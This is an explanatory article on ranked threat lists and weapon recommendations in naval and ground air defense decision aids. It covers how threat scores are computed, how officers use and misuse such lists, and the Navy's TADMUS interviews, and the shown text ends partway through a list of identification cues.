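# Ranked threat lists and weapon recommendations in air defense and missile control

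## What a ranked aid shows, and to whom

Threat evaluation and weapon assignment aids are computer programs that help a military crew decide which approaching aircraft or missile to deal with first, and which weapon to use against it. They work on tracks, which are objects that the sensors are following, each with a number, position, course and speed. The program gives each track a threat value, a number indicating how dangerous it is, and often shows the tracks in a ranked list with the most dangerous at the top. Some programs also rank weapons, with the most suitable first.

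Such programs exist on land as well as at sea. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, describe one that assigns threat values to aircraft and uses them to propose engagements to an operator. Cambridge Pixel, a radar software company, sells a product that scores threats and assigns a weapon to each. Most research on how people use these lists, however, started with warships.

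### The combat information center

A warship's crew fights air battles from the combat information center, where the ship's sensor data and radio reports come together. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), count more than 20 consoles in a typical center, with up to eight different interface formats, and note that the crew still writes some critical data by hand on a whiteboard or notepad. The commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who fights the ship on the captain's behalf, make the decisions. Specialists give them information on identification, electronic emissions and the state of the air picture.

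The load on those two officers is easiest to see in a simulator. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, put six pairs of experienced officers through four scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Each scenario had 11 to 14 tracks that needed attention and many others in the background. An officer with complete data on a track would weigh about twelve cues, or pieces of information, such as altitude, speed or country of origin. Few cues are enough on their own to show whether a track is a threat. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be collecting targeting data or may have an ordinary reason to slow.

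Memory is the other difficulty. On the consoles of the time, an officer checking whether a track was descending had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, read that it was now at 10,000, and subtract, while cycling through three or four tracks a minute. Hutchins and colleagues also cite older psychological work which found that keeping a list in one's head takes effort and leads to errors, more so when the list has an order, and even more when the order keeps changing. A crew's mental list of threats is ordered and the order keeps changing, which is probably the best plain argument for letting a machine keep it.

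Hutchins and colleagues name two incidents as the impetus for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a Navy program that paid for research on training and on decision aids, including a prototype with a list of priority tracks. In 1987 the officers of the frigate USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft in the Persian Gulf to be harmless and did not engage it. The aircraft attacked, killing members of the crew. In 1988 the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacker, and the ship shot it down, killing everyone aboard. The crew of the Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five people in the combat information center, each at a separate display, reported that the airliner was descending, but the ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing.

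The crew of the Stark missed a real threat, while the crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for one. An aid that only made officers quicker to treat a track as hostile would have helped the Stark but still endangered the airliner. Neither incident shows that a ranked list would have changed the outcome. Hutchins and colleagues partly attribute the Vincennes crew's altitude error to displays that showed no history, which is a separate problem from the lack of a ranking.

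### Two steps, two orders

Threat evaluation means judging how dangerous each track is to the ship or to whatever the ship is defending. Weapon assignment means deciding which weapon engages which target. Irandoust and Benaskeur, in *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, treat these as separate steps that each end in a ranked list. The first list ranks tracks by danger, and the second ranks them by when the ship should engage them. Weapon assignment can also produce an ordered list of weapons for one target. The patent *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment* describes a system in which a high enough threat index triggers a trial calculation of intercepts, which yields a recommended set of weapons in order.

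A ship may need to engage a less threatening missile before a more threatening one. Irandoust and Benaskeur give an example with two approaching anti-ship missiles. If the ship engages the more threatening missile first, the other will have entered the fire control radar's blind zone by the time that engagement ends, and the ship's own missiles need that radar for guidance. If the ship engages the less threatening missile first, it can still engage the other afterwards. The threat list and the engagement list therefore correctly rank the two missiles in opposite orders.

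The same paper places a feasibility check, called engageability assessment, between the two steps. It removes options that won't work, for example because the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a ship may use force) forbid them, the magazine is empty or the target is out of range. A track gets a score of zero if the ship has no workable option against it. According to Irandoust and Benaskeur, modern navies commonly set engagement priorities from the threat list and consider such limits only later. An officer who has just read the threat ranking may then see a different ranking without warning. Irandoust and Benaskeur expect him to be inclined to reject the recommendation unless the machine can show him the reason.

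### The same scene in five formats

In an invented example for comparing the formats, a frigate off a coast has five air tracks on its sensors and three missiles ready to fire. Missile A reaches 60 nautical miles, B reaches 35 and C reaches 10. Threat values run from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

| Track | What the crew knows | Range (nautical miles) | Threat value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | Replies as a civil airliner; 31,000 feet, on an air route | 45 | 1.4 |
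| 4102 | From a hostile airfield, no reply; 3,000 feet, fast, closing | 28 | 6.1 |
| 4103 | Origin unknown, no reply; 14,000 feet, descending, closing | 34 | 5.9 |
| 4104 | Helicopter from an oil platform; 500 feet, moving away | 12 | 2.1 |
| 4105 | Neutral patrol aircraft; 9,000 feet, circling | 38 | 2.9 |

A designer could display these facts in at least five ways. The middle column below covers the choice of track, and the last column covers the choice of missile once the officer has chosen track 4102.

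| Format | Tracks | Missiles for track 4102 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | 1. 4102; 2. 4103; 3. 4105; 4. 4104; 5. 4101 | 1. B; 2. A; 3. C |
| Filtered list | 4102, 4103 (by track number) | A, B (by launcher position) |
| Annotated list | 4102: high, hostile origin, low and fast; 4103: high, descending, no reply; 4105: low, circling; 4104: low, moving away; 4101: low, airliner | B: 80% chance of a hit; A: 75%; C: out of reach |
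| Single recommendation | 4102 | B |
| Map with dimming | All five in position; 4101, 4104 and 4105 faint | Circles for the reach of A, B and C |

A ranked list shows tracks or weapons in a computed order of priority. It includes everything in the scene but does not show how far apart the items are in priority. Tracks 4102 and 4103 are nearly tied, and both have much higher priority than 4105, but the screen shows each track one line below the last. An officer who sees only the ranks cannot tell that the choice between first and second place is nearly arbitrary.

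A filtered list shows all the options that meet the hard constraints, unranked. Here the track filter keeps tracks that are closing and have not replied as friendly or civil, and the missile filter keeps missiles with enough range. The officer has less to read but must do the final comparison himself. He also can't see the excluded items, which matters if a constraint was wrong or circumstances change. For example, track 4105 might stop circling and turn toward the ship. The dimmed map dims much the same tracks that the filter would remove but leaves them visible, so he could still notice the turn if he happened to look.

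An annotated list adds a probability, a confidence level or a reason to each item. The example in the table keeps the machine's order, but a designer can also annotate a filtered list, which makes the formats harder to compare. If officers do better with a ranked list that includes reasons than with a filtered list without them, either the order or the reasons may explain the difference.

### Where the formats fall on the scale of automation

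Researchers often describe such differences with a ten-step scale of levels of automation. The scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Later writers reworded the lower steps, and the version in general use is roughly as follows.

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
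2. The computer offers the complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
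10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

A plain table of all five tracks, sorted by number, is at level 2, the filtered list is at level 3, and the single recommendation is at level 4. The dimmed map is close to level 3, although it still shows the complete set.

A ranked list falls between levels 3 and 4 of the scale, because it leaves several options open but its top line is in effect a suggestion. Where it falls may depend more on the reader's situation than on the design. An officer with five minutes can compare the options on the list, while one with thirty seconds may read the first line and act on it, and for him the aid is at level 4 whatever the designer intended. The scale sorts systems by how much of the choosing the computer does, so it doesn't account for annotation or how well the computer explains its recommendations. A single ship can also be at two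 levels at once, if it has a ranked list for threats but a single suggestion for the missile.

### Ways of going wrong with a list

Automation bias means accepting a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, or while ignoring such evidence. Suppose that 4102 is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and that a radio report saying so has just reached the center. An officer who engages 4102 because it is at the top of the list shows automation bias, whether he ignored the report or never asked if there was one.

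Anchoring is the pull of a person's judgment toward the first value or option seen, even when the person goes on to consider others. An anchored officer may study all five tracks carefully, but he starts from 4102 and checks whether any of the others is clearly more threatening. In a near tie, he will tend to decide that none is and stay with 4102. If the list had opened with 4103, he might have chosen that track instead. Liebhaber and Feher include anchoring among the biases that a threat display should help its users avoid.

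Reduced checking means inspecting less of the available evidence because the machine has already given an answer. It overlaps with automation bias, but an experimenter can measure it directly, for example by counting how many tracks an officer opens before he decides. It is also much of what the Navy wanted from an aid, because an officer who opens two tracks instead of five saves time he badly needs and loses nothing if the list is right. Baseline checking is also incomplete. The experienced personnel in Liebhaber and Feher's research typically consulted 6 to 13 of the 18 cues it identified.

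All three can lead to the same wrong choice, so researchers cannot distinguish them by recording only the choice. An experiment also has to record what the officer looked at, and preferably in what order.

The resulting errors come in two kinds. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the officer fires at the friendly 4102. An error of omission is missing something because the aid did not flag it, as when the officer overlooks 4105 turning inbound because it is faint on the map or absent from the filtered list. A single recommendation probably produces mainly errors of commission, while filtering or dimming probably produces mainly errors of omission. A ranked list can lead to both, since the officer may wrongly fire at a track near the top or overlook a threat near the bottom.

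Hutchins and colleagues use the same two words more broadly, for any wrong action and any missing action. Their figures come from crews using simulations of existing shipboard displays, before the new prototype. On average, those officers carried out half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. Among the errors the researchers attributed to a loss of situation awareness (the officer's grasp of events around the ship), 55% were wrong actions, most often an improper warning to an aircraft, and 45% were failures to act. Crews without the new aid thus made many errors of both kinds, and a missed track counts against a ranked list only to the extent that officers without the list would have caught it.

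## How the machine computes the order

A program first gives each track a threat value, then uses those values to put the tracks in order. Engineers have published many ways to calculate threat values. Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, counted 38 criteria across 56 studies. The most common were distance, speed, altitude, direction and type of target. The methods used on ships and in missile batteries may differ from the published ones. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, note that builders usually keep the inner workings of their systems secret.

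Some of the sorting happens before scoring. In the process that Roux and van Vuuren describe, a separate track management step classifies each aircraft, and only hostile and unknown aircraft go on to threat evaluation. A hostile aircraft that someone has marked as friendly therefore gets no threat value.

The same review divides threat into capability, the power to do damage, and intent, the will to do it. Capability is fairly easy to estimate from an aircraft's weapons and its distance. Intent can't be measured directly, so a program has to infer it from cues such as heading, altitude and fire control radar emissions. An aircraft descending toward a ship may be starting an attack or an approach to a nearby airport, and its track can look the same at first.

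### Rules and thresholds

The crudest score is a flag that is either on or off. Roux and van Vuuren's 2008 design for ground-based air defense has three levels of scoring that run at the same time, and it uses flags at the lowest level. Some flags depend on a fixed limit and turn on when, for example, an aircraft enters a prohibited zone or starts jamming. Others compare an aircraft with its own past and turn on when, for example, its speed leaves a band around its average so far.

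Flags require very little knowledge of the enemy, but they cannot order the tracks because all flagged aircraft tie. A small difference in altitude can also decide whether a flag is set. If the limit is 10,000 feet, an aircraft at 9,900 feet sets off the flag and one at 10,100 feet doesn't. A flag for changed behavior stays off if an attacker flies fast and low from the moment the radar picks it up.

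Fuzzy logic softens the cutoffs between categories by letting an aircraft count as, say, 60% low and 40% medium, and then blending the rules for both. The difficulty is that the number of rules rises with the number of cues, as Taşdemir and Atan point out. A complete rulebook for six cues with three levels each has 729 rules. With twelve cues, about as many as an experienced officer weighs, it has 531,441. Designers therefore tend to use few cues.

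### Distance and time

Shipboard systems generally rank threats by time until impact, giving the highest priority to the threat with the least time, according to *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time* (Laird, 2016), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. This requires each threat's speed as well as its radar position, while ranking by distance requires only the position.

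Roux and van Vuuren describe two ways to estimate how long an aircraft will take to reach a defended asset. A program can assume that the aircraft will keep its present course and speed, or it can assume the worst case, in which the aircraft turns toward the asset as tightly as it can and then flies at it at top speed. They also suggest measuring the time to weapon release, since an aircraft with a long-range missile can attack well before it arrives.

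These measures can produce completely different rankings. Suppose three aircraft, A, B and C, are flying straight at a ship. C carries a missile it can release 25 nautical miles from the ship. A and B have no such standoff weapon and must reach the ship to attack it.

| Aircraft | Range (nautical miles) | Speed (knots) | Time to the ship | Time to weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 300 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
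| B | 60 | 900 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| C | 40 | 480 | 5 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Ranking the aircraft by distance gives the order A, C, B. Ranking them by time to the ship gives B, C, A, and ranking them by time to release gives C, B, A. Each aircraft is first on one of the lists, even though every sensor and program has worked correctly. An officer using the distance list would be watching A while C was less than two minutes from firing.

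Ranking C first requires information about the missile that a radar position does not provide. If C had to come within 5 miles to release it, the time to release would be 4.4 minutes and B would rank first.

Roux and van Vuuren would let the operator see such lists separately or merge them, for instance by consensus ranking. One simple method is the Borda count, which with three aircraft gives two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with four points, followed by B with three and A with two. If nobody knew about the missile, there would be only two lists to merge, one by distance and one by time to the ship, and all three aircraft would tie with two points each.

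None of these measures includes the damage an aircraft could do. Laird separates danger from urgency and argues for engaging the threats that pose an immediate danger first, even if others have more destructive power.

### Weighted cues

A weighted score can combine any number of cues. The program converts each cue to a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. The weights may come from officers' ratings of the cues, as in one Navy algorithm, or from trial runs.

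Çöçelli and Arkın (2017), in *A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data*, drew on earlier studies of officers and adjusted the weight of each factor after trials. They wrote their program for ships without the better sensors, so it uses only position, speed and course. For aircraft, the time before a hit has the most weight, followed by speed, maneuvering, heading and distance. Because the program gets no altitude and no reply to an identification challenge, an airliner and a bomber that fly the same path at the same speed get the same score.

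The choice of weights can decide which aircraft ranks first. Suppose the machine scores the three aircraft above on only two cues, closeness and speed. Closeness is 1 minus the range as a fraction of 100 miles, which gives A 0.70, C 0.60 and B 0.40. Speed is a fraction of 1,000 knots, which gives A 0.30, C 0.48 and B 0.90. With weights of 0.70 on closeness and 0.30 on speed, A leads with 0.58, followed by C with 0.56 and B with 0.55. With weights of 0.65 and 0.35, B leads with about 0.58 and the other two have 0.56. A designer would have trouble justifying one pair of weights over the other. No pair puts C first, because its missile isn't among the cues.

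The designer also has to choose how to scale each cue. Dividing speed by 2,000 knots instead of 1,000 would halve every speed score, which would change the order in the same way as halving the weight on speed. Roux and van Vuuren complain that military decision models often add or subtract quantities with different units. Converting everything to a scale from 0 to 1 removes the units, but the designer still has to decide how much a difference in speed should count relative to a difference in distance.

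On land there may be several assets to defend. The overall threat value of aircraft $j$ in Roux and van Vuuren's design is then

$$T_j = \sum_k w_k T_{jk}$$

where $T_{jk}$ is the aircraft's threat value toward asset $k$, and $w_k$ is the priority of that asset, with all the priorities adding up to 1. Suppose that an airfield has a priority of 0.7 and a bridge 0.3. An aircraft that scores 0.9 against the bridge and 0.1 against the airfield gets 0.34 overall. Another that scores a middling 0.4 against both gets 0.40 and ranks higher, although the aircraft heading for the bridge is the more obvious attacker.

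### Probabilities

At the most elaborate level of the 2008 design, the threat value is the probability that an aircraft will disable a given asset within some period. Roughly, the program multiplies the probabilities that the aircraft will attack, that its weapon will hit if it does, and that a hit will disable the asset. It does this for every combination of aircraft type, weapon and attack technique the enemy might be using, then adds up the results, weighting each by how likely that combination is.

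With probabilities, unlike weighted scores, a value of 0.2 is twice as bad as 0.1, and someone could in principle check the values against what happened over many encounters. The drawback is that the model depends on detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and habits. Roux and van Vuuren propose starting with expert opinion and intelligence reports for several of the terms. They would run the model in the background, alert the operator when one combination stands out, and let an operator without reliable data switch it off.

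Çöçelli and Arkın use probability more narrowly, to mark the tracks that deserve a closer look, because an officer working down a ranked list has no indication of where he can stop. Their program uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability with new evidence. The cue scores are the evidence, and each round starts from the probability calculated in the last one.

The calculation leaves out the time before a hit, because that time depends on speed and the method assumes that the cues are independent. But the program also feeds in much the same evidence each round, which is not independent either, and this is probably why the results tend toward 0 or 1 after a few rounds. An officer should not read 0.99 from such a program as a 99% chance. The published tests used synthetic scenarios with one moving object each, so they show how a rating changes over time but not whether the program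 ranks several objects correctly.

### Neural networks

A neural network learns its weights from examples, so the source of the correct answers in those examples matters a great deal. Records of real tracks and what each aircraft later did would be ideal, but they are scarce and often confidential.

Taşdemir and Atan took 223 targets and their threat scores from the results tables of the 56 studies and described each target by 26 criteria. The studies supplied only 1,552 of the resulting 5,798 data points. They filled in the other 4,246, or 73%, mostly with averages or medians from similar targets. They then trained the network to reproduce the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the published score and a weighted score of their own, neither of which records whether an aircraft attacked.

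Their own score weights each criterion by how often the studies used it. Distance, which 49 studies used, has a weight of 0.133. A missile launch by the target, which only three used, has a weight of 0.008. An officer under fire is unlikely to give distance so much more weight than a missile launch.

On the test data, about 45 of the targets, the network's output had a correlation of 0.96 with the score it was supposed to reproduce. This measures agreement with published scores and a formula, not with real events. The test was probably also easier than it looks, because missing inputs were filled in partly from targets with similar threat scores, so some inputs already contained information about the score.

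In the same study, 38 experts ranked 20 types of target for engagement. Their rankings differed widely, so a network trained on expert opinion would have had no single ranking to learn. The authors acknowledge that they have not fully tested the network on the noisy, incomplete data of real combat.

Training on outcomes is easier in a simulation. *Eval-PPO* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a tower defense game in which a tower can lock onto at most three approaching monsters. The program learns by trial and reward, getting 0.2 points for a kill, losing 1 for each attack on the base, and gaining or losing 5 for winning or losing the game. A network estimates how well the game is going by adding up one number per monster, and that number becomes the monster's rating.

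The success rate was on average 17.84% higher than with a rule that gave equal weights to features such as position, speed and health. That rule was untuned, however, which makes it a weak baseline. Every monster in the game is an enemy, so the task doesn't involve determining identity or intent, which the officers of the Stark and the Vincennes misjudged.

### What a ranking leaves out

As with tracks 4102 and 4103, a ranked list doesn't show how close two scores are, even when they differ by less than the likely error. Taşdemir and Atan give an example with five aircraft, in which a bomber has a threat score of 0.730 and the others have 0.638, 0.632, 0.628 and 0.590. The bomber's score is well above the rest, but the other four are within 0.048 of one another. The network's mean squared error on test data was 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05, so those four aircraft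 could be ranked in almost any order.

The ranking also doesn't show uncertainty in the inputs. In the same example, the distance is missing for all five aircraft, so the program had to estimate the criterion with the largest weight. The method partly accounts for missing information by treating it as a criterion of its own, so that a target gets a higher threat value if the sensors have reported little about it. This helps keep poorly observed aircraft from dropping to the bottom. But two aircraft can then have similar scores, one because it is dangerous and the other partly because little is known about it. An officer might want to fire at the first and take a closer look at the second.

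Probabilities have the same problem once a program has multiplied them together. Suppose one aircraft is 90% likely to attack, with a 40% chance of a hit and a 40% chance that the hit does enough damage. A second is only 20% likely to attack, but its other two chances are 80% and 90%. The product is 14.4% for both. A radio warning might be enough to deal with the second aircraft, which probably doesn't mean to attack, but would probably waste time on the first.

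The model also lacks some facts, such as a pilot's radio call or a warning from headquarters. The officer has to consider these himself, and he can't tell from a rank alone which facts the program has already counted. Showing probabilities or reasons beside each item can restore some of the missing information.

### Why the order keeps changing

In Roux and van Vuuren's design, the program keeps the list current by recalculating the threat values whenever the track data change or at fixed intervals. Typical search radars update a track about every ten seconds at long range and at least once a second at short range.

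A ranking by distance can change even if no threat maneuvers. On the distance list above, A leads at 30 miles and B is last at 60. Three minutes later A and B are both 15 miles away and C is at 16, and from then on B leads. The order by time to the ship doesn't change, because with steady courses and speeds all the times shrink at the same rate.

Turns affect any score that uses heading. One of Roux and van Vuuren's measures is the cosine of the angle between an aircraft's course and the direct line to the asset, with zero for anything flying away. An aircraft flying straight at the asset scores 1, one 60 degrees off scores 0.5, and one 90 degrees off scores 0. An aircraft turning at three degrees a second can go from 1 to 0 in half a minute. If it weaves 60 degrees to either side as it approaches, its score swings between 1 and 0.5, and it may repeatedly swap ranks with a steadier aircraft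 although its destination has not changed. The ship's own movement can also reorder the list, since Çöçelli and Arkın's program updates its ratings whenever the track or the ship changes course or speed.

A designer can damp these changes, but doing so adds some delay. In one of Çöçelli and Arkın's scenarios, an object approached the ship and then turned away. Its rating dropped with the turn, but it stayed marked as a target for a while because each new probability started from the last one. Çöçelli and Arkın consider this reasonable, since the danger might not have passed. In another scenario, an aircraft's rating sometimes rose sharply but too briefly to affect the mark, which would be a drawback if the aircraft had been starting an attack. Taşdemir and Atan cite a 2005 paper by Allouche on the same problem, which its title calls "threat stabilization".

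### From the threat list to a weapon plan

Weapon assignment has a standard mathematical form, which is to choose the numbers $x_{ij}$ that minimize

$$\sum_i V_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

- $i$ stands for a threat and $j$ for a type of weapon.
- $V_i$ is the loss to expect if threat $i$ survives.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one shot of weapon type $j$ destroys threat $i$.
- $x_{ij}$ is the number of shots of type $j$ at threat $i$, a whole number that may be zero.
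- $\sum$ means adding up over all threats, and $\prod$ means multiplying over all types of weapon.

The total number of shots of each type cannot exceed the number available. Since $1-p_{ij}$ is the chance that a shot fails, the product is the chance that every shot at threat $i$ fails, if the shots succeed or fail independently. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) starts from the equivalent problem of maximizing the expected damage to the targets, then adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective, so the result is a set of trade-offs rather than a single best plan.

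Suppose two threats have values of 10 and 8, and a ship has one shot each of weapon A and weapon B. Weapon A has a 0.9 probability of killing either threat. Weapon B has a 0.8 probability of killing the threat worth 10, but only a 0.3 probability of killing the threat worth 8.

| Plan | Loss from the threat worth 10 | Loss from the threat worth 8 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A at 10, weapon B at 8 | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 | 6.6 |
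| Weapon B at 10, weapon A at 8 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Both at 10 | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Both at 8 | 10.0 | 8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 10.6 |

One common method goes down the threat list and gives each threat in turn the best weapon still available. Roux and van Vuuren call this the threat-by-threat perspective. In this example it leads to an expected loss of 6.6, more than twice the 2.8 expected if the ship swapped the weapons. Both lists that an officer would see are still correct, since the threat worth 10 belongs at the top and weapon A is the best weapon against it. But weapon A is only slightly better than weapon B against that threat and far better against the other one, and an officer who takes the top weapon for the top threat has no reason to check this.

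Rank order would be the best plan here if weapon B killed the threat worth 8 with a probability above 0.775. The best plan also depends on the threats' values. If the top threat were worth more than 40 instead of 10, the ship would do best to fire both weapons at it. An officer who sees only the ranking can't tell whether the values are 10 and 8 or 50 and 8, though the best plan differs between the two cases.

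The formula also depends on the ratios between threat values, whereas a ranked list depends only on their order. Values of 10 and 8 must mean that the first threat would do a quarter more damage than the second. A weighted score of speed, heading and distance does not measure damage in this way, so a plan that is optimal according to the formula may not minimize the actual damage.

Comparing whole plans takes a lot of computation, because a ship with ten single shots and 13 threats has about 138 billion possible plans, even if it fires every shot. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) gives a method that gets as close to the best plan as desired in reasonable time, but only for a fixed number of targets. Many researchers use methods that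 find good plans without a guarantee, and *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites several that use genetic algorithms.

A single ship's problem can be small enough to solve exactly. Laird's program considers 312 pairings of weapons and targets, for four weapons and 13 targets over three time periods. It gives each pairing a reward based on the threat's priority, the time available and the probability of a kill, then finds the set with the highest total reward in two or three seconds on a laptop. According to Laird's thesis, existing ship systems pair each weapon in isolation and concentrate on the first available response to the most urgent threat. The program assumes that every engagement succeeds. Laird considers this harmless because the program can assign a weapon to a surviving target the next time it runs,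 but this works only if there is time for a second shot.

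## What naval officers said a priority list should do

Navy researchers asked officers about priority lists before testing one with crews. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, describes interviews with seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers about draft screens for the TADMUS prototype, including a Track Priority List. The officers averaged 18 years of service, and all had deployed to the Persian Gulf or the Mediterranean. Several already had a computed priority list on their ships, as part of Aegis (the Navy's main shipboard air defense system) or an older system, and some had stopped looking at it.

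### The list on the slides

Each line of the draft list began with a track's symbol and number. Four more columns followed:

- **Assumed intent:** up to three guesses at what the aircraft was doing, such as attack, harassment or reconnaissance.
- **Status:** whether the track needed immediate action, needed more information or was no factor.
- **Next action:** the next step in a response plan that the ship had prepared in advance.
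- **Permitted delay:** how long the officer could wait.

The officers saw a drawing with twelve lines, the last five of them tracks that were no factor. These were the first seven:

| Line | Status | Next action | Permitted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate | Engage | 30 seconds |
| 2 | Immediate | Lock on | 30 seconds |
| 3 | More information | Illuminate with radar | 24 seconds |
| 4 | More information | Report to senior | 60 seconds |
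| 5 | More information | First warning | 60 seconds |
| 6 | More information | Start electronic warfare | 120 seconds |
| 7 | More information | Request course change | 120 seconds |

The shortest delay is on line 3, so urgency alone did not determine the order. An officer would have had to work out the reason from the other columns. The delay could also belong to a different action from the one beside it. The program displayed the first pending action in the plan, but took the time from whichever pending action had the least time left. If an officer had 90 seconds to issue a warning and 40 seconds to report to his superior, the line would show the warning with 40 seconds. The designers assumed he had to finish the warning before he could report.

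The researchers offered two versions of this list. One had a column for a tag, a short label that a crew member had to type in. The other had the track's bearing, its compass direction from the ship, which the computer filled in. The bearing was preferred by 53% of the officers, probably eight out of fifteen, since no whole number out of sixteen gives that figure. Its supporters said that a bearing helps them find a fast track on the map before anyone has time to label it. An officer who preferred the tag pointed out that crews tag only the tracks they care about, so the tags would mark the important tracks independently of the computer's ranking.

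The officers also sorted cards with the names of the screens into piles for useless, useful and very useful. Scored as 0, 1 and 2, the priority list averaged about 1.6, using each officer's higher rating of its two versions. Rummel used the higher rating because officers who liked one version of a screen often rated the other much lower, even with the priority lists, which differed in only one column. He suspected that they were justifying their choice.

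Both versions had the same tracks in the same order, so the vote doesn't show whether officers should have a ranking at all. The usefulness ratings don't show this either, because officers were judging slides and could rate a list "very useful" whether its top line was right or wrong. Officers also can't easily report that a list has made them check less, because they don't know what more checking would have found. The interviews are better evidence of what officers would refuse to use and what they thought "priority" meant.

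### What "priority" means

Five officers discussed how to order the list, and they gave four different answers.

One captain wanted to keep the Aegis rule he knew, which ranks tracks by the last opportunity to engage, the latest moment at which the ship can fire and still intercept the track. A tactical action officer wanted to combine this with the track's identity and the time until the track can release its weapon. For identity, he would put hostile tracks first, followed by assumed enemies, unevaluated tracks and assumed friends. He added that the right order depends on the region and the political situation. Another captain suggested a similar rule that used weapon release range and flight profile. A commander with 80 months of watch experience rejected automatic ranking. The fifth officer thought the rule hardly mattered because the window had room for every important track.

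The rules can disagree about which track comes first. Suppose an airliner is flying toward the ship, and the last chance to intercept it is two minutes away. A hostile bomber is three minutes from releasing its missile, and the last chance to intercept it is five minutes away. Ranking by last opportunity to engage puts the airliner first, while ranking by identity or time to weapon release puts the bomber first. The Aegis rule works well for a captain who has already decided to shoot at everything on the list, but in a gulf full of airliners and oil company helicopters, he first has to decide whether to shoot at each one. The commander who rejected automatic ranking said he never used the Aegis list because its order was useless in ambiguous situations.

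His main objection was that the order depends on how far away each aircraft can release its weapon, and the crew usually doesn't know which weapon it carries. The earlier example supports him, since aircraft C's rank depended on its missile's range. He also found that automatic assumptions were usually too negative, so the machine would presumably rate many aircraft as more threatening than they were. He wanted to choose the priority tracks by hand, with the help of alerts, and enter a likely weapon and intent for each. The computer would then suggest responses. Rummel replied that someone should check whether automatic ranking was feasible, and develop the manual method if it wasn't.

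Another officer complained that an older priority list had been too slow and never up to date. Using more factors takes more computation, which was a constraint in 1995. Rummel recommended balancing the number of factors against the computation required, so that the top tracks would be within one or two ranks of their proper places. This is probably good enough for an officer who reads several lines, but one who reads only the first could miss the most dangerous track if it is on line 2 or 3.

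Some officers objected to other parts of the list. One captain wanted his people watching the map, and said that those who look at text are "dangerous to their own guys". He would also have removed the intent column. Several others said that in crowded coastal waters they would put more effort into identifying an aircraft than into guessing its intent, and would trust a computer's guess even less than their own. Rummel kept the intent column because it was integral to the prototype.

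He also turned down an officer's request to make the word "engage" flash. Several officers had told him in interviews that inexperienced tactical action officers tend to engage too early, and he thought highlighting the word would make this more likely.

### How they expected to use it

Eleven officers watched a scenario run and described how they would use the whole prototype. Five would look first at the evidence on a track, such as its altitude history, and then at the system's priorities and suggested responses. Three would do the reverse. The other three expected to use the system very little, mainly because it drew attention to one track at the expense of the overall picture.

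Starting with the list creates the greatest opportunity for anchoring and reduced checking, but the three officers who would start there described different ways of using it. If the track was fast, one would go straight from an alert to the suggested response and treat the evidence as background. The second expected to have dealt with the top track already, so he would scan the lines below it for "who to worry about next" and then check those tracks. The third wanted to know whether the system agreed with his own decision, and with a fast track he might not look at the list at all.

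Other officers would use the list to check their own judgment. One captain planned to look at it from time to time to make sure he wasn't concentrating on the wrong track. A tactical action officer who was otherwise reluctant to use the system would check whether his threat was on the first line. Both officers would form a judgment before seeing the rank, so they would be less likely to anchor on it. If the list differs from an officer's judgment, he has a reason to look again, but a match is reassuring only if the program doesn't make the same mistakes he does.

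The officers were describing what they thought they would do, after a few hours with a system they had never operated. Rummel expected that whether they started with the evidence or the machine's answer would depend on trust, time and how ambiguous the situation was, and left the question to experiments.

### How officers judge an aircraft

Experienced personnel who gave feedback on later versions of the prototype found its method of ranking tracks too simple. Liebhaber and several colleagues then ran studies between 1999 and 2001, which Liebhaber and Feher summarize. The participants averaged three and a half years of air defense work at sea, so they were probably much less senior than Rummel's captains and commanders.

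The researchers weighted the 18 cues by how often participants used each one and how early they turned to it. Six stood out, in this order:

1. Origin, meaning the country the aircraft probably came from.
2. The reply to an electronic identification challenge, which can mark an aircraft as friendly or civil.
3. Intelligence reports.
4. Altitude.
5. Closeness to a known air route.
6. Radar emissions, which often indicate the type of radar aboard.

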